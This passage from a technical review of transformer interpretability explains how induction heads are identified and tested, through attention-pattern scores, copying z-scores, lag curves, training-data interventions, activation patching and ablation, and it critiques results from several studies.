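The next test, also derived here, shows whether a head counts successors. In the prompt, the same pair A X occurs four times, followed three times by B and once by D, and the prompt then ends in A X:

$$\text{A X B} \;\dots\; \text{A X B} \;\dots\; \text{A X D} \;\dots\; \text{A X B} \;\dots\; \text{A X}$$

When the same A appears throughout, heads of order 1 and order 2 have the same four targets. A head that counts successors, like those in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, puts 0.75 of its attention on the three Bs and 0.25 on D. A head that attends only to the latest target puts all its attention on B, or on D if D comes last.

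One might want to place D in each of the four positions and average the results, to cancel out any preference for early or late tokens. That would be a mistake. A latest-target head gives D nothing in three of the four prompts and everything in the fourth, so its average is also 0.75 and 0.25. One has to measure how widely the head spreads its attention within each prompt, before averaging:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

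Here $w_j$ is target $j$'s share of the head's total attention to the targets. The result is 4 if the head divides its attention evenly among the four targets and 1 if it attends to only one of them. A head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would get 1.9.

TransformerLens provides a published alternative. Its default measure adds up the attention on all marked positions, so it can't distinguish a 0.2/0.8 split from a 0.5/0.5 split. Its "abs" measure compares each attention weight with a predicted value. If the predicted value is 0.25 for each of the four targets, then at the final query the counting head scores 1 and the latest-target head scores -0.5, while the default measure gives both heads 1.

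A head that attends evenly to the whole sequence also passes the counting test, because three quarters of its attention on the four targets goes to B and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4. The test is therefore useful only for heads with a high corrected target score.

Copy suppressors such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small are harder to rule out. If earlier heads have counted the successors and predicted mostly B, a copy suppressor will attend mostly to the Bs without counting successors itself. Adding a few Bs after tokens other than X should identify a copy suppressor, because it will attend to those Bs too.

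### The sign of the output

None of these tests shows whether a head makes the attended token more or less likely. Şahin and colleagues found that heads with high attention scores can do either, so each head's output also needs to be measured.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* published a suitable one.

 That 2026 paper examines heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond when a prompt suggests an answer, and checks that they aren't simply induction heads. It measures how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the target token, and compares this with the head's effect on 512 random tokens that don't appear in the sequence. If $o_t$ is the head's output at the query and $u_b$ is the unembedding vector of the target token $b$, one can write the comparison as

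$$z = \frac{u_b \cdot o_t - \text{mean}_v(u_v \cdot o_t)}{\text{sd}_v(u_v \cdot o_t)}$$

where $v$ runs over the 512 random tokens. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed the thresholds for both attention and copying.

Reversing the sign of a head's output reverses the sign of $z$, so a suppressing head gets a negative value. The logit attribution score that Aoyama and colleagues use can't be negative because, like the original copying score, it keeps only the positive contributions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) also pairs an attention score with a copying score, and calls a head an induction head only if its copying score is positive.

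Doubling a head's output leaves $z$ unchanged, so a head with a negligible effect on the prediction can have a large $z$. The numerator alone gives the size of the effect in logits and is worth reporting too. The score $z$ also includes the effects of other positions. For example, a head might put 10% of its attention on the target and 60% on another position whose contribution happens to raise the target's logit. Replacing $o_t$ with $A_{t,j}W_O W_V x_j$, the part of the output that comes from the target, avoids crediting the target with this effect.

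On the unequal-count prompt, the same measurement shows whether the frequencies affect the output. If the OV circuit copies B and D equally well, a statistical induction head should raise B's logit about three times as much as D's. A suppressing head that counts should lower the two logits in the same ratio.

### Where the attention peaks

Backward-copying heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, so their induction target scores are low. Plotting attention against lag, the distance from that earlier occurrence, can reveal them. The earlier occurrence is at lag 0 and the induction target is at lag 1. Ji-An and colleagues published such curves for GPT-2 small. Head L5H1, the strongest by their attention score, also attends more to positions within two tokens of the earlier occurrence than to those further away, and more to later positions than to earlier ones.

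Mistry and colleagues count a head as an induction head if its curve over lags -10 to 10 peaks at lag 1, however small the peak. With 21 lags and 144 heads, about seven heads would meet this criterion by chance, and four did in their untrained model. A head that attends to all the tokens around each earlier occurrence, like the one Saanum and Schulz found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, can also meet it.

A peak at lag 0 corresponds to a high same-token score. Sabry and Belz use this score for backward copying, but duplicate-token heads also score high on it. Applying the $z$ measurement to the token before the earlier occurrence can help distinguish the two, because a backward-copying head should raise that token's logit and a head that only detects repetition should not.

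### Expected results for each kind of head

The table gives the results ideal heads should produce. The target score leaves out the first token and covers only queries where the head can find a match. The two contrasts are for C X D second and A X B second. The fourth column is $N_{\text{eff}}$ on the unequal-count prompt.

| Head | Corrected $S_1$ | Order contrasts | Targets used, of 4 | Effect on target's logit | Peak lag |
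|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, latest target only | 1 | -1, 1 | 1 | Raises | 1 |
| Statistical, order 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 4 | Raises | 1 |
| Statistical, order 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | Raises | 1 |
| Soft matching, $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.8$ | Falls with length | 0.38, 0.38 | 4 | Raises | 1 |
| Suppressing, order 1, counts successors | 1 | 0, 0 | 4 | Lowers | 1 |
| Copy suppressor | Follows earlier heads | Follow earlier heads | Follows earlier heads | Lowers | 1 |
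| Matches by meaning, order 1 | High on random tokens, lower on text | 0, 0 | 4 | Raises | 1 |
| Backward-copying | About 0 | Undefined | Undefined | None; raises the token at lag -1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | About 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Varies | 0 |

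## Whether a high score shows what a head contributes

A head can attend to the right token and raise its logit without changing the model's predictions much. Other heads may have the same effect, and later layers may make little use of its output or cancel it. To find out how much a model depends on a head, researchers have to intervene by changing the training data, removing the head, or moving its output into another prompt.

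### Adding copying exercises to the training data

If in-context learning depends on induction heads, training that strengthens these heads should make a model better at learning from examples. Sabry and Belz tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The baseline models trained only on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The others also saw short exercises, each made of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. One version repeated the tokens in order, another reversed them, and a third chose between the two at random. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises displaced some ordinary text.

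The exercises' effect on induction scores depended on model size. At 0.13 billion parameters, two heads scored above 0.5 in the baseline, three after forward exercises, four after mixed ones and one after reversed ones. Induction heads also appeared about three layers earlier than in the baseline, and about two layers earlier in the 0.5-billion models. In the largest models, the baseline had 12 heads with a measurable score, but the model with forward exercises had six. The exercises therefore didn't reliably increase induction, although the paper's abstract claims that they did.

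Reversed exercises didn't raise the same-token score for backward copying. The highest value came from a model that had practiced copying forwards.

In-context learning didn't improve consistently either. On 14 standard benchmarks, the average scores of models of the same size were within about a point of each other. That is weak evidence, because on many of these benchmarks the models did little better than guessing. Sabry and Belz also used 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples in the prompt. They then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer, or one random head per layer, and measured the relative change in accuracy:

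| Parameters | Exercises | Accuracy | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | None | 5.3% | -22.6% | +17.0% |
| | Forward | 4.1% | -4.9% | +7.3% |
| | Reversed | 3.8% | -5.3% | +5.3% |
| | Mixed | 5.2% | -19.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 billion | None | 9.6% | -14.6% | -4.2% |
| | Forward | 7.8% | -10.3% | +3.8% |
| | Reversed | 8.4% | -8.3% | -1.2% |
| | Mixed | 10.4% | -12.5% | 0.0% |
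| 1 billion | None | 20.0% | -19.5% | -4.0% |
| | Forward | 15.2% | -14.5% | -2.6% |
| | Reversed | 14.7% | -12.9% | +0.7% |
| | Mixed | 14.9% | -8.7% | -4.0% |

At every size, the baseline lost the largest share of its accuracy without its top induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary text leads a model to rely on a few induction heads, while the exercises create redundant ones. They distinguish a mechanism that is visible in the scores from one that the model needs, which they call "load-bearing".

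The distinction is useful, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The smallest models barely learned from the examples, since shuffling the answers in the prompt did not hurt their performance. Their accuracy was also so low that a 20% change is only about one percentage point. The largest models give clearer results, but the exercises had reduced their number of induction heads, so a smaller drop may mean only that there were fewer of them to remove.

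The choice of heads is also a problem, because most of the heads removed were not induction heads. The paper describes choosing the top 2% in each layer, with a minimum of one, which always means exactly one head. This gives 30 heads in the 1-billion models, but only 12 in the baseline and six in the forward version had a measurable induction score. Without these 30 heads, the baseline would still have an accuracy of about 16%, better than any of the intact models that had done the exercises. Its advantage probably comes partly from the additional ordinary text it was trained on, which also gave it a lower perplexity (14.1 against 14.9).

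### Tracing a head back to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from the heads and looked for the training examples that had produced them. For each example $z$, they estimated how much giving it more weight in training would change a chosen measure $f$ of the head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example, and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. We take gradients only with respect to the head's own weights. A positive value means the example should increase $f$.

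For induction heads, $f$ was how much the head directly raised the logits of the right tokens on repeated random sequences. The group then retrained small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, after duplicating or removing the examples with the highest values. Duplicating them made induction heads form faster, and removing them delayed formation. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files and LaTeX code.

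When the group replaced $f$ with a measure of attention alone, the examples it selected were less effective. This may be because a head's attention pattern doesn't depend on its own $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the gradient of an attention score with respect to these matrices is zero. The ranking therefore omits any effect an example has on how the head learns to copy the token it attends to.

This is a good reason to include the output when asking how a head formed. It doesn't show that attention scores pick out the wrong heads, since Chen and colleagues used such a score to choose the heads and follow their development.

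Chen and colleagues' data changes also affected in-context learning, which seems to contradict Sabry and Belz. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and got worse when they formed more slowly. But Chen and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the first 50. A model that copies repeated names and phrases does better on this measure almost by definition, whereas learning a task from ten examples usually takes more than copying. The HAPAX results support this distinction, since that model copied badly but still learned many tasks from examples. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have learned more than induction from the influential training data.

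### Moving a head's output into another prompt

Patching measures what a head contributes more directly than a score does, by copying the head's output from one run of the model into another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* to separate heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word.

Their example is "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The clean prompt contains some random tokens, "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again and *w*. In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is nothing to copy. The group took one head's output at the last random token before the final *w* and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If this makes *ax* more likely after *w*, the head's output must have contained information about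 more than the next token.

Let $P_h$ be a probability in the corrupted prompt with the output of head $h$ patched in, and $P_0$ the probability without it. The concept copying score averages the effect on the second token, $c_2$, over a set $C$ of multi-token names:

$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P_h(c_2) - P_0(c_2)\big]$$

The token copying score uses a set $R$ of random token strings instead of names, and measures the effect on the first token:

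$$\text{token copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[P_h(r_1) - P_0(r_1)\big]$$

The first token of a name wouldn't help to separate the two kinds of head, because both should make it more likely.

Feucht and colleagues compared these scores with two attention scores. If $t$ is the last random token in the second copy and $c_m$ is the last token of the name, the attention scores are

$$\text{next-token matching}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\tilde A_{t,\,r_1}, \qquad \text{last-token matching}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\tilde A_{t,\,c_m}$$

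The first is close to the standard induction score. The tilde means the group multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled the results to sum to one. This gives less weight to positions such as the start marker, where a head may attend without retrieving much. The score reflects the size of the retrieved vector, but not which tokens that vector makes more or less likely.

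In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. The correlations were also significant in the other three models (Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). Squaring the Llama-2-7b correlations shows that next-token matching accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying, and last-token matching for about 19% of the variation in concept copying. The matching scores are therefore good enough to find candidate heads, but not to rank heads by how much they contribute.

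The standard score can also miss important heads. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into *window*, *p* and *ane*, a token-copying head attends to *window* and a concept-copying head attends to *ane*. Only *window* is an induction target in the usual sense.

To test whether the model needs both kinds of head, the group replaced the outputs of the top heads with their averages. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words. Without the concept-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated exactly, for example by changing "cases" to "times". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

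A head's output at one position can affect the next position only through attention in later layers, so a head in the last layer always has a concept copying score of zero. This may partly explain why the group found concept-copying heads mostly in earlier layers.

Suppressing heads are hard to detect too. In the corrupted prompt, the probability of the correct random token is already close to zero, so a head that lowers it further scores about zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Measuring logits instead of probabilities would avoid this. The effects can also be tiny. Head 14.1 has by far the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, at only 0.0011.

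### Heads with several functions

Even a causal score measures only what a head does on one kind of prompt. Luger and colleagues give an example from Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to work out how long a line is. On ordinary text, the same head connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as *interpret* and *ability*. It also connects the two parts of a year, attending from *776* to *1* when the tokenizer splits 1776 into *1* and *776*.

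A test on any one of these patterns would describe the head accurately but incompletely. The group found that the three functions form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that they are different. Even a function that seems obvious can have unexpected limits. For example, the tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

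A head that seems to have several functions may have only one. Another head in the same model was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it was most active were multiple-choice questions, and it also helped to classify sentiment and keep track of speakers in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think its one general job is to find and copy content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, but they have checked only a handful of examples.

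The tokens may not show what a head is responding to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the group changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With a score that compares only tokens, this attention would look like noise.

These three heads aren't known to be induction heads, but induction heads can also have several functions. The head that matches rhymes also performs ordinary induction. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 has the highest score both for concept copying and as a "function vector" head, one whose output indicates which task the model should do. In translation prompts, patching the outputs of the top concept-copying heads changed which word the model translated, while patching those of the top function-vector heads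 changed the language it translated into.

### Removing a head can mislead too

Ablation, or removing a head, can test what the head contributes, but it is easy to do incorrectly. A common programming mistake is to delete part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared this method with the correct one by removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn while the model completed a repeated list of four words. The two methods' results had almost no correlation (0.06), and their top five heads had none in common.

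Done correctly, the ablation gave very stable results, but three of the five most important heads (0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10) are in the first layer, where induction is impossible. Removing one of the five lowered the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for a random head. But removing them also harmed an unrelated arithmetic task, and the difference between the two tasks was no larger than one might expect from random heads. The five heads may do something that the model needs for almost any text. Some of the damage may also come from Huang's setting the heads' outputs to zero, which a model never encounters in training.

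Ablation can also underestimate a head's contribution when other heads can replace it. Chen and colleagues found that some induction heads in Pythia-160M became stronger when a change in the training data weakened others. Wang (2026) avoided this problem in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* by removing a group of heads with closely connected weights, which eliminated 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. The group included all five of the model's known induction heads and some others, so the figure doesn't show how much the five contribute by themselves.

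### The case for attention scores

Huang's results also support using attention scores. A researcher relying on ablation alone would have picked out several heads that can't perform induction, but could have excluded them using the standard induction score. Unlike ablation, this score measures whether a head attends to the position that induction requires.

Attention scores also take very little compute. A single run of the model on a sequence provides the attention patterns of all its heads, and Fedorchenko and Alumäe scored every head in a language model with 40 short random sequences. Patching tests one head at a time, so testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b on the 1,024 names that Feucht and colleagues used takes more than a million runs. Patching also requires a second prompt that removes the right information and nothing else, whereas the standard score needs only random tokens.

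There is some evidence that a head's attention score tracks the effect of removing the head. Chen and colleagues followed an induction head in Pythia-14M through training and measured how much the logit of C fell at the end of A B C … A B when they removed the head. This effect rose at the same time as the attention score and responded in the same way to changes in the training data. However, they studied only one head in a very small model, and they chose that head because it was a strong induction head. The prompt also repeats two tokens, so the test couldn't distinguish a head of order 1 from a head of order 2.

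Attention scores therefore work well as a first screen if a causal test follows. Fedorchenko and Alumäe added such a test, with random heads from the same layers as a control. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses a weaker control, random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. These may come from different layers than the heads being tested, and removing a head can have very different effects in early and late layers. Matching the layers, as Huang also did, makes it easier to attribute the damage to induction.
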